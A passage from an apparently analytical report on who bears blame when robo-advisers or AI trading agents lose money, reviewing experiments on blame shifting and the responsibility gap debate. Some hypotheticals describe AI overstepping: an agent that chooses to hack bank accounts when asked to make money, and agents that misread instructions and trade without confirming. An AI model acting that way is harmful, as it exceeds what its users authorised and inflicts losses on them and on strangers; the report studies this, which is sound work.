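When the recommendation came from a human expert, managers who could shift the blame changed the figure by an average of 2.8%, compared with 5.1% for those who could not. As a result, the forecasts of those who could shift the blame were slightly less accurate. The chance to shift blame had no such effect when the recommendation came from an AI. Managers changed the figure by 6.0% if they could blame the AI and by 5.2% if they could not, and the two groups' forecasts were equally accurate.

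Managers seemed willing to shift blame to a person but not to a machine. Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers doubted their superiors would accept blaming a machine. Managers who felt more at ease with interactive machines did appear more willing to blame the AI. These findings are tentative because the smallest group had 23 people and the main difference between human and AI advisers narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some managers may also have left the figure unchanged just to avoid the writing, though this would not explain why the adviser's identity mattered.

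One contrary result is that managers who could shift the blame felt less responsible for the forecast, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Relying on a machine may therefore ease a person's conscience even if it is a weak excuse to a superior. How outsiders assign blame is a separate question, and a retail investor usually has no superior to convince.

The experiment also shows how blame can lead to commission errors. The more managers changed the recommended figure, the better they expected their forecasts to be, so many of them seem to have realised that the recommendation was weak, yet some left it alone. Teaching these managers to spot bad advice would not help, because their problem was not over-trust. A professional who signs off a model's trades faces a similar temptation if following the model is easier to defend than overruling it.

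In a second experiment with 407 participants, Back and colleagues found that people consulted a human-like robo-adviser less often than a plain button that displayed the same advice. The opposite might be expected if human traits make a machine a better scapegoat. The human-like adviser had a name and a picture and could chat. When participants had to ask for advice, they asked the human-like adviser 3.1 times on average and pressed the button 5.5 times. Almost 30% never asked the human-like adviser for a recommendation, compared with 12.5% for the button. When the advice appeared automatically in every round, the design made no difference to how readily people sold losing assets.

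Back and colleagues think that asking a human-like adviser for help feels more like admitting incompetence. Typing a question also takes more effort than pressing a button, an explanation the researchers argue against but cannot rule out with their design. Either way, protecting one's self-image can reduce reliance as well as increase it, since it may lead some investors to avoid asking for advice and others to blame the adviser.

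### Does automated advice reduce self-blame?

Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019), in *Following wrong suggestions*, tested whether people feel better about a bad decision when a machine suggested it. Participants imagined going to a shop to buy a particular smartphone, accepting a recommendation to buy another, and later finding that their first choice would have been better. The recommendation came from either a shop assistant or an algorithm-based website. Participants rated their regret, disappointment, guilt and sense of responsibility from 1 to 10, and did so again for a scenario set a year later.

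People who had followed the website felt less responsible for the choice than those who had followed the assistant. Their ratings averaged 6.6 against 8.4 in the earlier scenario and 6.4 against 8.1 in the later one, but only the later difference was statistically significant. Regret, disappointment and guilt did not differ in either scenario.

This evidence is weak. The researchers kept only 38 of their 85 participants, having removed most of the rest for inconsistent answers or for taking too long. They compared four feelings in two scenarios, which made eight comparisons. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still appear significant about a third of the time. Nobody had bought a phone or lost any money. Answers varied more among those who had followed the website, so the average may hide people who blamed themselves a great deal.

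If the pattern is real, using a machine relieves people of some responsibility but does not make them regret the outcome any less. That would be a puzzle for the theory, since shifting blame is also supposed to reduce regret over a purchase.

### Choosing the algorithm is also a decision

Blaming a machine is a weak excuse in one respect, because the investor chose the machine. Chang and colleagues recognise that investors in a losing fund could likewise blame themselves, because the losses follow from their choice of manager as well as the manager's choice of assets. The researchers argue that people who want an excuse will take one that is available, and the sales of losing funds suggest that many do.

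Some automated services should give investors less of an excuse for losses than others. A robo-adviser that follows fixed rules resembles an index fund, which gives investors little to blame. A trading agent that picks its own stocks is more like an active manager, whom investors can more easily blame. But a customer who tells an agent to buy $200 of Ford stock has made the decision alone, and the software engineer Jake Nesler could hardly blame an agent for taking risks when he kept pushing it towards bolder trades.

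Small changes in wording may affect which of these comparisons a customer makes. Chang and colleagues suggest that fund companies could reduce withdrawals after losses by encouraging investors to feel that the decisions are their own. A brokerage could try the same by labelling an agent's trades "your strategy", or it could make the decisions feel like the AI's by inviting customers to hire an AI manager.

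A trading agent's chat history may also affect how customers react to losses, because it records their instructions and often their reasons. A customer who rereads the conversation after a loss would be reminded of those reasons, much as the students in the trading game were. These experiments did not test whether people treat software as they treat fund managers. If they do, the reminder would lead customers who see the trades as their own to hold losing stocks longer, and customers who see the trades as the agent's to stop using the agent sooner.

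## Whom people blame when an automated decision loses money

Investors who have lost money may want somebody else to blame. Relatives, journalists and jurors usually have no such motive, but their judgement can affect a firm's reputation and sometimes what it has to pay. Most experiments on blame for automated decisions measure whom onlookers like these blame, whether or not the blame is deserved. In several, people blame an algorithm less than a human who makes the same mistake, but the results differ on whether the company or the user is blamed more.

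### How people decide whom to blame

The path model in *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes blame as the result of a sequence of judgements. When an event breaks a norm, people first ask whether somebody caused it. If nobody did, they blame no one. If somebody did, they ask whether that person acted intentionally. For an intentional act, the amount of blame depends on the person's reasons, and a good reason can remove most of it. For an unintentional act, it depends on whether the person should have prevented the event (obligation) and could have done so (capacity).

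The order matters because intention is irrelevant until people have found someone who caused the event, as Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) explain in an earlier chapter. Blame also harms both the critic and the person at fault. According to *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, an article on the same model, communities therefore expect critics to justify their blame with evidence.

Suppose a customer connects an outside agent to a brokerage account, leaves trade approvals off and tells the agent to put $4,000 into a well-known chipmaker. The agent buys shares in a small company with a similar name. The shares fall 30% before the customer notices, a loss of $1,200.

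The agent placed the order, the customer connected the agent, the developer built the model and the broker executed the trade, so all of them helped to cause this loss. None of the people involved meant to buy the wrong company, so under the path model, blame depends on whether they had an obligation to prevent the loss and the capacity to do so. The customer had an obligation if the broker's terms made the customer responsible for monitoring the account. The customer could have stopped the trade by turning approvals on, but could do little once the order had gone through overnight. The developer should have tested the model on companies with similar names and could have made it confirm the choice. The path model therefore predicts that onlookers will blame both the customer and the developer, in proportions that depend on how much the onlookers expect of a customer who was asleep.

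If the agent buys the right company and its shares fall by 30% on unexpected news, the model predicts no blame, because nobody broke a norm or could have prevented the fall. In practice, people often blame someone anyway.

Software also poses a new problem for the model. Stafford (2015) notes in *Persuasive blame and third party blame* that people in the model blame agents, not objects or actions. An onlooker who sees a trading system as a mere tool will look for a person to blame, while one who thinks it decides for itself may blame the system.

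### Blame for bad luck

Blaming someone for bad luck is a form of outcome bias. Early experiments on this bias usually asked people to judge a character in a story. *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013) tested whether the bias also affects what people do with real money.

In the main version, 304 economics students played ten rounds in fixed roles. In each round, one student (the chooser) picked either a sure amount or a lottery for another (the recipient), such as $9 for certain or a 25% chance of $30. Everyone then watched the roll of a four-sided die that decided the lottery, so the recipient learned how the lottery would have turned out even if the chooser had taken the sure amount. The recipient could then give up to $15 of the researchers' money to the chooser and to another chooser picked at random. The pairs never met again, so the payment could not influence how the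 chooser treated the recipient later.

| Chooser's decision | Average payment if the lottery won | Average payment if the lottery lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sure amount | $8.32 | $10.17 |
| Lottery | $12.24 | $4.22 |

The row for the sure amount gives the clearest evidence of outcome bias. The die had no effect on what these recipients earned, yet they paid the chooser $1.85 less when the lottery would have won. The gap is much larger when the chooser picked the lottery, but part of it may be because the recipients had just won or lost. After adjusting for the recipient's earnings and the quality of the decision, the researchers estimated the effect of the die at $4.42 for the lottery and $1.67 for the sure amount.

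A bad mood alone does not explain this, because recipients who were worse off than they could have been gave more to the other chooser, who had nothing to do with the decision. Recipients also rewarded better decisions, paying about 49 cents more for each extra dollar that the chosen option was worth on average. In two later versions, where recipients paid choosers partly or wholly out of their own money, the effect of the die when the chooser had taken the sure amount fell to between about $0.80 and $1.10.

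Gurdal and colleagues argue that this behaviour has a rational origin. Clients usually cannot see how carefully somebody has made a decision for them, so paying for good results gives that person a reason to be careful. In their model of such a contract, the client pays only when the decision turned out to be the better one. If the lottery wins with probability P, the best contract satisfies

(payment for choosing a winning lottery) / (payment for avoiding a losing one) = (1 − P) / P

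With a 25% chance of winning, the payment for choosing a winning lottery is three times the payment for avoiding a losing one. Always picking the lottery then earns as much on average as always picking the sure amount, so the only way to earn more is to find out which option is better. As predicted, the ratio between the students' payments was smaller when the lottery was more likely to win. On this account, the students applied a sensible habit where it did not fit.

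Punishing losses makes more sense for some automated investments than for others. A client's anger has no effect on the software, but it may make the firm behind it try harder. That incentive is weak, though, if the results are mostly luck. A sound robo-adviser can have nearly as many losing years as one with hidden costs, so clients who punished every losing year would punish the honest firm nearly as often.

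Outcome bias may also work differently when people judge a machine. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that participants generally blamed AI systems about as much as humans or corporations. But when an AI caused harm, participants blamed it less, and thought it had known less, than when it got lucky and caused none. The researchers' preferred explanation, which they have yet to test, is that people want a human to answer for the harm. If this also happens in investing, a loss would turn attention away from the software and towards the people around it. However, their story was about farming, and FinBot's participants rated the losing robo-adviser much less dependable than the winning one, which suggests that investors do hold losses against an automated adviser.

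### When a human and an algorithm make the same mistake

Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, compared people's reactions to the same error by a human and by an algorithm. They recruited 880 people online and analysed the answers of 709 who passed attention checks. Each participant read about John, who was refused a job or a mortgage because of a mistake. A human made the mistake in some versions and an algorithm made it in others.

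| Reaction, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Human made the mistake | Algorithm made the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Found the mistake acceptable | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Had negative feelings about it | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Blamed the decision maker | 3.81 | 3.38 |
| Held the decision maker accountable | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Forgave the decision maker | 2.75 | 2.47 |
| Wanted to fire the human or stop using the algorithm | 2.44 | 3.38 |

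Participants found an algorithm's mistake harder to accept than a human's, yet they blamed the algorithm less. They also forgave it less, so leniency alone probably doesn't explain the lower blame. Renier and colleagues conclude that people reserve blame and forgiveness for humans and see a faulty algorithm as something to repair or replace. The difference in blame was larger than the difference in feelings, which was small.

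The last row needs more caution, because firing someone takes away their job and switching off a program does not. When asked whether they would keep using the company, participants gave almost identical answers after the human's mistake (2.83) and the algorithm's (2.80). They did not say how much they blamed the company, so the experiment cannot show whether the blame the algorithm escaped went to the company instead. Renier and colleagues do cite earlier research in which people held organisations less accountable for technological failures than for human ones.

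Blame did not depend on how well the algorithm usually performed in the story, whether John had lost a job or a mortgage, or how badly the refusal hurt him. This makes it more likely that the pattern extends to other decisions.

Machines do not get less blame in every experiment. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants blamed a robot adviser more than a human one for recommending inaction in a moral dilemma, with average blame ratings of 5.3 for the robot and 3.4 for the human. When the advisers recommended action, the evidence of a difference was inconclusive. People may expect a machine to give a particular answer to a moral dilemma and blame it for giving another. That expectation would matter less for a choice of index fund.

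### When somebody chose to use the machine

When an algorithm makes a mistake, onlookers may judge both the mistake and the person who decided to rely on the algorithm, such as a financial adviser who lets software run a client's portfolio. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl studied that decision in a laboratory in Germany (*Hiding Behind Machines*, 2022).

Each of the 149 participants solved ten visual puzzles in at most five minutes. They then chose whether to base another participant's bonus on their own answers or on a delegate's. For some, the delegate was a person in the room, and for others it was an algorithm programmed to perform as well as the people in that session. One of the ten answers, drawn at random, determined whether the other participant received the bonus.

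Participants could then add up to €4 to the earnings of the person who had made this choice for them, or subtract up to €4. They set an amount for each possible case before learning which one had occurred. On average, they added money even after a failure, so "punishment" in this experiment mostly means a smaller reward.

After a failure, delegating to a human made no real difference to what people received. Those who had relied on their own answers received €0.73 on average, and those who had delegated to a human received €0.83. In the group with the algorithm, people who had relied on their own answers received €0.85 and those who had used it received €1.30, a statistically significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine can help people escape punishment.

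The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. After a failure, people who had used the algorithm received an extra €0.44, and people who had used a human delegate received an extra €0.10. The difference is about €0.35, but the reported figures imply a standard error of roughly €0.27, so it could easily be chance. When the outcome was good, people who had used the algorithm also received about €0.32 more than those who relied on their own answers. That difference is not statistically significant, but it suggests some participants may have approved of using the algorithm whatever happened.

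Participants did not seem to expect this leniency. They delegated to the algorithm 56% of the time and to a human 46% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. They delegated mainly because they doubted their own answers. Feier and colleagues worry that companies could learn to exploit the effect by blaming their software for failures. That concern applies more to advisers and fund companies than to retail investors, because each delegator in the experiment risked somebody else's money.

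### When the machine cannot take the blame

In a lawsuit, the blame people would give to an AI system has to fall on someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who receives it by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four stories in which an AI system contributed to harm through a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript or deleted business data. The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that ran the system, its user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

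Of the 190 participants who answered enough of the check questions correctly in both stories, 36% gave the AI some fault at least once. The AI received some fault in about a quarter of individual verdicts. This happened more often in the two stories where the company had helped cause the harm, so people were not faulting the AI only as a substitute for an innocent company.

Three participants happened to give the same answer for the leaked manuscript, assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but their second answers differed.

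| Juror | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave all of the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Increased every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved fault to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

How often blame "leaks" from the AI to the user or victim depends on how the AI's share should be reassigned. If the company should take all of it, as an employer answers for an employee, blame leaked in 71 of 97 verdicts (73%). If every party's share should grow in proportion, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The proportional measure better shows a shift in people's opinions, because it does not count as leakage the verdicts of jurors who kept the human parties' relative shares the same. By that measure, blame leaked in about 7% of all verdicts in the experiment.

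When a retail trading agent loses money, the customer is both the user who gave the instructions and the victim. If the three verdicts above concerned such an account, the customer would bear 45%, 53% or 70% of the fault.

The experiment also tested the path model. Participants answered yes or no to whether each party had caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When the answers placed one party higher on the path than another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares of fault had been shuffled at random. When two parties had the same answers, their shares were within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of comparisons, against 27% by chance. The model is therefore much better at predicting which party gets more blame than how much each gets.

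In a final stage, most participants learned about a legal rule under which a small change in the fault they assigned could greatly change who had to pay. Only 10 of their 258 verdicts crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. Participants did not seem to decide on the compensation they wanted and then assign fault to match.

### How instructions and developers change the blame

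In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants about Henry Brown, who uses an AI system that hacks hundreds of bank accounts and causes millions of dollars in losses. In some versions he orders the hacking, while in others he only asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and it chooses the method. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so blaming one party more did not require blaming another less.

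| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | n/a |
| User asks only for money | 50 | 74 | n/a |
| AI sets the goal and the method | 49 | 73 | n/a |
| User orders the hacking, developer had ignored a warning from tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks only for money, developer had not tested the system enough | 36 | 68 | 82 |

People blamed the user much less when the AI chose the method, but letting the AI choose the goal as well did not reduce that blame further. This suggests that onlookers will blame a customer who orders a particular trade more than one who asks a trading agent to find good opportunities. Any further freedom the agent has may matter less to them.

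In the version with the vague request, adding the developer reduced the user's blame from 50 to 36, even though Henry now left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping and the developer said it expected users to provide constant oversight. That statement resembles Robinhood's disclosures, which make customers responsible for monitoring their agents. Participants seem to have given this statement little weight compared with the developer's failure to test the system.

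This result is less certain than the effect of the instructions. Carro and Lagnado compared groups of 56 and 78 people from different experiments, and the difference was only just statistically significant. The new story also introduced a developer who had done something wrong, and a careful developer might not have drawn any blame away from the user.

In another experiment, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame on the user in the vague version fell to 28. People may blame each party less when more parties are involved. This would matter for retail trading, where one company often supplies the model and another executes the orders.

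Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, having an AI make the vague request and Henry decide to hack the bank. His blame averaged 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it made the same decision. Like Renier's participants, their participants judged a machine less harshly than a human who did the same thing.

### The moral crumple zone

M. C. Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who has little control over such a system but takes the blame when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the human protects the technology and the company behind it. This could happen to a customer who is legally responsible for monitoring an agent that trades overnight, or to a portfolio manager who has to approve hundreds of a model's trades in a morning.

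Some results fit the idea. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Edmond Awad and others in which people blamed a human driver more than an automated car when both had made mistakes. In Nguyen's own experiment, some jurors assigned more fault to the user or the victim once they could no longer blame the AI. Renier found that people blame an algorithm less than a human. This fits one half of the idea, that the machine escapes blame, but no human was supervising the algorithm in those stories.

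Other results go against it. Henry received the least blame of the three parties when he had made only a vague request, although he was the nearest human and had failed to supervise the system. Feier and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed humans who monitored an AI less than humans who worked alone. In their own experiment, people who used a machine were treated slightly more leniently, but this is not a direct test because those people could choose whether to use it.

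The experiments suggest that onlookers sometimes, but not usually, treat the user as a moral crumple zone. None of the experiments varied the user's control while keeping everything else the same, so they do not show whether the amount of blame is out of proportion to that control. An experiment on investing could describe one losing trade and vary only whether the customer could approve it beforehand, cancel it within an hour, or just read about it the next day. If customers received the same blame in all three versions, that would be strong evidence of a moral crumple zone.

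The path model suggests that the risk is greatest when a company's terms oblige a customer to monitor an agent without making the customer any more able to do so. Onlookers who know only about the obligation will probably blame the customer, while those who know that the agent traded at 3 a.m. may not. The same applies to professionals who sign approvals, because outsiders can easily see a signature but not how many trades were waiting for one. The experiments so far have not tested a supervisor of this kind.

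### What carries over to investing

None of these experiments showed people a robo-adviser or trading agent losing an investor's money. The stories in the mock-jury experiment were not about investing, and Feier's participants worked on puzzles. Half of Renier's participants read about an unjustified mortgage refusal, which is a clear mistake, while a losing trade may not be. Carro and Lagnado's story involves large financial losses, but they come from a crime against strangers. *Why Blame?* is the closest to investing because it involved real money and a risky choice made for somebody else, but the choosers were human.

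Outcomes probably affect blame in markets too. The effect appeared with real payments, even though everyone could see that a die decided the result, and in markets bad luck is harder to tell apart from a bad decision. Instructions probably still matter as well, since a customer who chooses a stock has done more to cause a loss than one who leaves the choice to an agent. How blame is divided between customer and company is much harder to predict. Lawful investing rarely involves anything as shocking as a bank robbery, and in most of these stories the AI harmed someone other than its user. Onlookers may have less sympathy for a customer who hoped to profit from the agent, but no experiment here measured that.

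The type of loss should also matter. If an agent buys the wrong company's shares, the mistake is obvious, and people may react like Renier's participants, who wanted the algorithm repaired or replaced. If it buys the right shares just before a bad month, its owner is more likely to face the kind of blame that Gurdal's students gave for the roll of a die.

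## Is anyone truly responsible? The responsibility gap argument

Responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and onlookers sometimes blame people who don't deserve it or overlook people who do. When a person makes a bad investment decision for a client, somebody usually deserves blame. Some philosophers argue that when an autonomous system makes the decision, it may be that nobody does, and they call this a responsibility gap. If they are right, some customers who lose money to a trading agent have nobody to hold to account, and anyone blamed for those losses is a scapegoat.

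### The argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) compares machines that learn with ordinary ones. An ordinary machine comes with a manual, or at least a shared understanding of how it works. Because operators know what the machine will do, they accept responsibility for the results by starting it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but the candle's maker is to blame if the candle explodes.

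A machine that keeps learning after it is sold disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts its own settings to the traffic in an office tower. It makes an executive wait half an hour on the 34th floor and miss a business meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its settings since it was installed. Matthias also doubts that an expert could approve each decision, since people often use such machines where no expert is available or where decisions come too fast for one to review.

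The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody controls or foresees the particular decisions of a learning system.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for those decisions.

Robert Sparrow applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. Champagne and Tonkens summarise his argument in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. On their account, such robots would be independent enough for people to deny responsibility for the robots' actions, yet too unlike people to be meaningfully blamed.

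In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one kind of gap, in culpability, or deserved blame for wrongdoing. They argue that there can also be gaps in accountability, when people cannot explain decisions to those they affect or officials cannot explain them to the public. Gaps in active responsibility can arise when designers and users do not know of their duty to prevent harm or cannot fulfil it. A financial adviser who cannot tell a client why the software recommended a fund leaves an accountability gap even if the fund is good.

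They also point out that a system that does not learn can still be unpredictable, because it is opaque or because many people and programs interact. In finance, a robo-adviser with fixed rules hardly fits the second premise, but a trading agent that interprets plain English is hard to predict even when its model does not change between trades.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) adopts Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap. Such a gap exists when something that can act but cannot bear responsibility causes an outcome, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal human who had done the same thing would have been. An algorithm's losing trade meets the last condition if a human money manager who had made the same trade would have been fully responsible for the loss.

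### Must anyone foresee the particular mistake?

The first premise is ambiguous, because a person can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing when it will happen or to whom. Matthias rejects this reply. Matthias argues that knowing 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, so it does not help settle who is responsible.

Requiring control over an outcome before holding anyone responsible seems too strict. A fund manager who picked a client's shares by rolling dice would have no control over which shares came up, but would plainly be responsible for having rolled the dice. Philosophers who deny the responsibility gap can say the same about autonomous systems, because the person who starts the system controls whether anyone runs the risk, even without controlling how it turns out. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*,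 counts Himmelreich among these philosophers.

Whether a mistake is foreseeable also depends on who is trying to foresee it. Suppose that a trading agent misreads one instruction in 1,000 and that a broker's 150,000 customers each give it ten instructions a month. The broker should expect 1,500 misreadings a month. If misreadings occur independently, the total will be between roughly 1,420 and 1,580 in 95% of months. A single customer should expect one misreading every 100 months, or about eight years. The broker can therefore predict the monthly total closely, while most customers will have no experience of such mistakes when their first one occurs.

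In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of their own, runs over a child. Most people would be appalled if the driver shrugged and called it bad luck. Kiener concludes that the driver is answerable, which means owing the family an explanation and an acknowledgement, without being blameworthy. On this view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind. Neither condition requires fault or foresight of the particular accident.

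A defender of the responsibility gap can accept all this and reply that it doesn't address the gap, because owing an explanation is less than deserving blame, and being responsible for taking a risk is less than being responsible for the harm. Kiener agrees about blame. People who take a justified risk that turns out badly are not at fault, so whether anyone deserves blame depends on whether it was right to take the risk.

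### The decision to deploy

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a car company's manager can deserve blame for putting a vehicle on the road while knowing that nobody could sufficiently predict its behaviour. They are less sure about the engineers, who have less say in such decisions. List likewise doubts that unpredictability alone excuses a manufacturer or operator, and wants to prevent people from escaping responsibility by handing risky decisions to a machine and then blaming the algorithm.

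Matthias answers that society cannot do without these systems, since simpler programs cannot explore planets or control complex traffic. If deploying the system was the only reasonable choice, it is hard to blame anyone for doing so.

This answer is weak in personal finance. An investor who wants no surprises can buy an index fund, use a robo-adviser with fixed rules or have a trading agent ask before each order. A broker that offers unsupervised trading and a customer who turns it on have both chosen a less predictable product over more predictable ones. The choice may be sensible, but each should be able to give reasons for it.

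*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) rejects the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap at all, and so opposes both those who would halt AI development because of the gap and those who look for ways to bridge it.

### Can a firm be responsible when its employees are not?

A company might deserve the full blame for a harm even if no individual does. List's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. Holding the company itself responsible could have closed the gap.

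According to List, a company can bear responsibility if it can judge right from wrong and act on that judgement, has the information it needs to do so, and controls its choices. Well-run companies meet the first requirement through procedures such as ethics committees and compliance departments. A broker probably meets the other two better than any of its employees or customers, because it can pool the records of every account and switch the agent off for everyone.

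List believes that AI systems could in principle meet the same requirements, though the systems of 2021 did not. List suggests that, until they do, regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if legal representatives take on full responsibility for it, backed where necessary by assets or insurance. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that such an agreement can fill a gap only by relying on existing principles for holding groups responsible, so AI needs no special rule. Both positions depend on the idea that a firm can be responsible in its own right.

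This idea helps when the firm as a whole failed, but it helps less when the firm took every reasonable precaution, because then it has the same excuse as a careful individual.

### Three losses

A robo-adviser might put a client into the example portfolio used earlier, with an expected return of 6% a year and a standard deviation of 12%. The portfolio suits the client, the firm has explained the risk, and in the first year it loses 10%. A loss at least that large should happen in about one year in eleven. There is no responsibility gap here, because nobody would hold a human manager responsible for the same loss on the same portfolio. Matthias similarly holds that if a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars and loses it in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. On Kiener's theory, the firm may not even be answerable for the loss, because it met its duty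 to keep the risk at the agreed level. The client can still reasonably expect the firm to explain what happened.

In another case, a firm's testers discover that its model treats two funds as if they balanced each other, although both hold mostly the same technology companies. Fixing this would delay the launch, so the managers launch it anyway without telling anyone. Technology shares then fall, and a client with $50,000 loses 22%, or $11,000, when a properly diversified portfolio would have lost 14%, or $7,000. The firm is responsible for the extra $4,000, even though it could not have known when the fall would come or which clients it would hurt. Matthias could agree, since he allows that a lift maker might be responsible for selling lifts without properly disclosing their dangers. The managers would have been just as wrong if technology shares had risen and the client had made money.

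The third case involves a customer who owns $8,000 of oil shares and has connected a trading agent to both a brokerage account and a household budget. The customer writes, "Cut my exposure to oil by half before the weekend," meaning that the agent should sell $4,000 of the shares. The agent sees in the budget that the family spends a lot on petrol and heating. It calculates that the family would lose money overall if oil prices rose, and that buying another $4,000 of oil shares would halve this exposure. The shares fall 20% over the weekend, and the customer loses $2,400 instead of $800. Suppose also that the broker and the developer had tested the agent thoroughly and that nobody had thought of this reading.

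Of the three cases, only this one has a plausible gap. A human assistant who did this would be responsible, because a competent assistant would have asked what the customer meant. But here nobody gave the order to buy or knew of a flaw. Matthias would say that the agent made the decision and that blaming any of the people around it would be unjust.

Those who deny the gap would say that misreadings in general were foreseeable, even if this one was not. A broker can guard against them without predicting each one, by having the agent ask for confirmation whenever an instruction has more than one reasonable meaning or an order would increase a holding that the customer asked to reduce. If such a check was easy to add and the broker left it out, the broker was at fault and there is no responsibility gap.

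Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also discuss a middle position, held by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and people accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller think people can accept AI failures on similar terms, provided the technology reduces the overall risk and keeps the risk to each person as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have long-established standards of care for bridges, whereas people disagree about the standard for AI. They also think it unwise to let engineers set that standard alone.

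Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that people should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps. This argument may have merit for tragic choices, but deciding whether to ask a customer what "exposure" means is not a tragic choice.

The case for a responsibility gap is therefore narrow. A gap arises only when no reasonable check would have caught the mistake, and it covers only blame, since on Kiener's theory the broker, the developer and perhaps the customer would still be answerable. The case also weakens with time, because once the broker has a record of this misreading, similar ones are foreseeable. A firm that then does nothing is in much the same position as the firm that hid its model's flaw.

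### Losses that only look like gaps

It can seem that nobody is responsible for a loss for reasons that have little to do with the responsibility gap argument. The simplest is bad luck, as in the robo-adviser's first year. The client may feel that somebody ought to pay for a 10% loss, but there is no wrong decision for anyone to be responsible for.

Suppose an AI agent buys too many shares because a data supplier sent a price late, an engineer had removed a limit on order size, and the customer had turned approvals off. Each can blame the others. Philosophers call this spreading of responsibility the problem of many hands, and it arose in bureaucracies and companies long before AI.

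Kiener argues that in such cases there is too much responsibility rather than too little. Following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, Kiener rejects the idea that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people become involved. Someone can be fully responsible without being the only one responsible. The mock jurors studied by Nguyen and colleagues had to make their shares of fault add up to 100%. On Kiener's view, this misdescribes what each party owes the victim, though it is a sensible way to divide a bill. How much a person contributed may affect how strongly they are obliged to explain themselves, but not whether they are obliged to.

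When many people contribute to a loss, nobody has time to question them all, and picking out a few seems arbitrary. Kiener's solution is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. If the broker agrees to answer for every trade its agent makes, customers can fairly direct their questions to it.

The reverse problem arises when one party is clearly responsible but outsiders cannot prove it. For example, an account statement cannot show whether overtrading was a deliberate way to generate fees or the result of poor judgement. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and divides it into epistemic gaps, which the name suggests concern knowledge, and misalignments of control. Missing evidence and missing control need different remedies. List mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka to equip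 autonomous systems with an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct how a system reached a decision.

An investigation can change whether a loss looks like a responsibility gap. If Lobstar Wilde, the agent that gave away its tokens, had misread an instruction, the loss would be a candidate for such a gap. But the agent's maker traced it to a software crash, which made it look more like a failure that a builder could reasonably have guarded against.

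But records have limits. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that experts may be able to explain a complex system's behaviour only afterwards. Such an explanation shows what went wrong, but not that anyone could have known beforehand.

### Does "I accept all risk" make the investor responsible?

A broker might ask customers to tick a box that says "I accept all risk" before they turn on a trading agent. Whether this settles who pays for losses is a legal question, separate from whether the customer deserves the blame. Philosophers writing about the second question have mostly discussed soldiers and doctors.

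Champagne and Tonkens propose that a sufficiently senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. They compare this to a patient's consent to surgery, which in their view transfers some of the responsibility to the patient.

Kiener argues that nobody can take on blame in this way. Whether people deserve blame depends on whether they are at fault, and signing something does not change that, just as people do not become hateful by announcing that they are. In the oil case, the customer wrote an ordinary sentence that the agent misread, and ticking a box a month earlier did not make the sentence any more careless.

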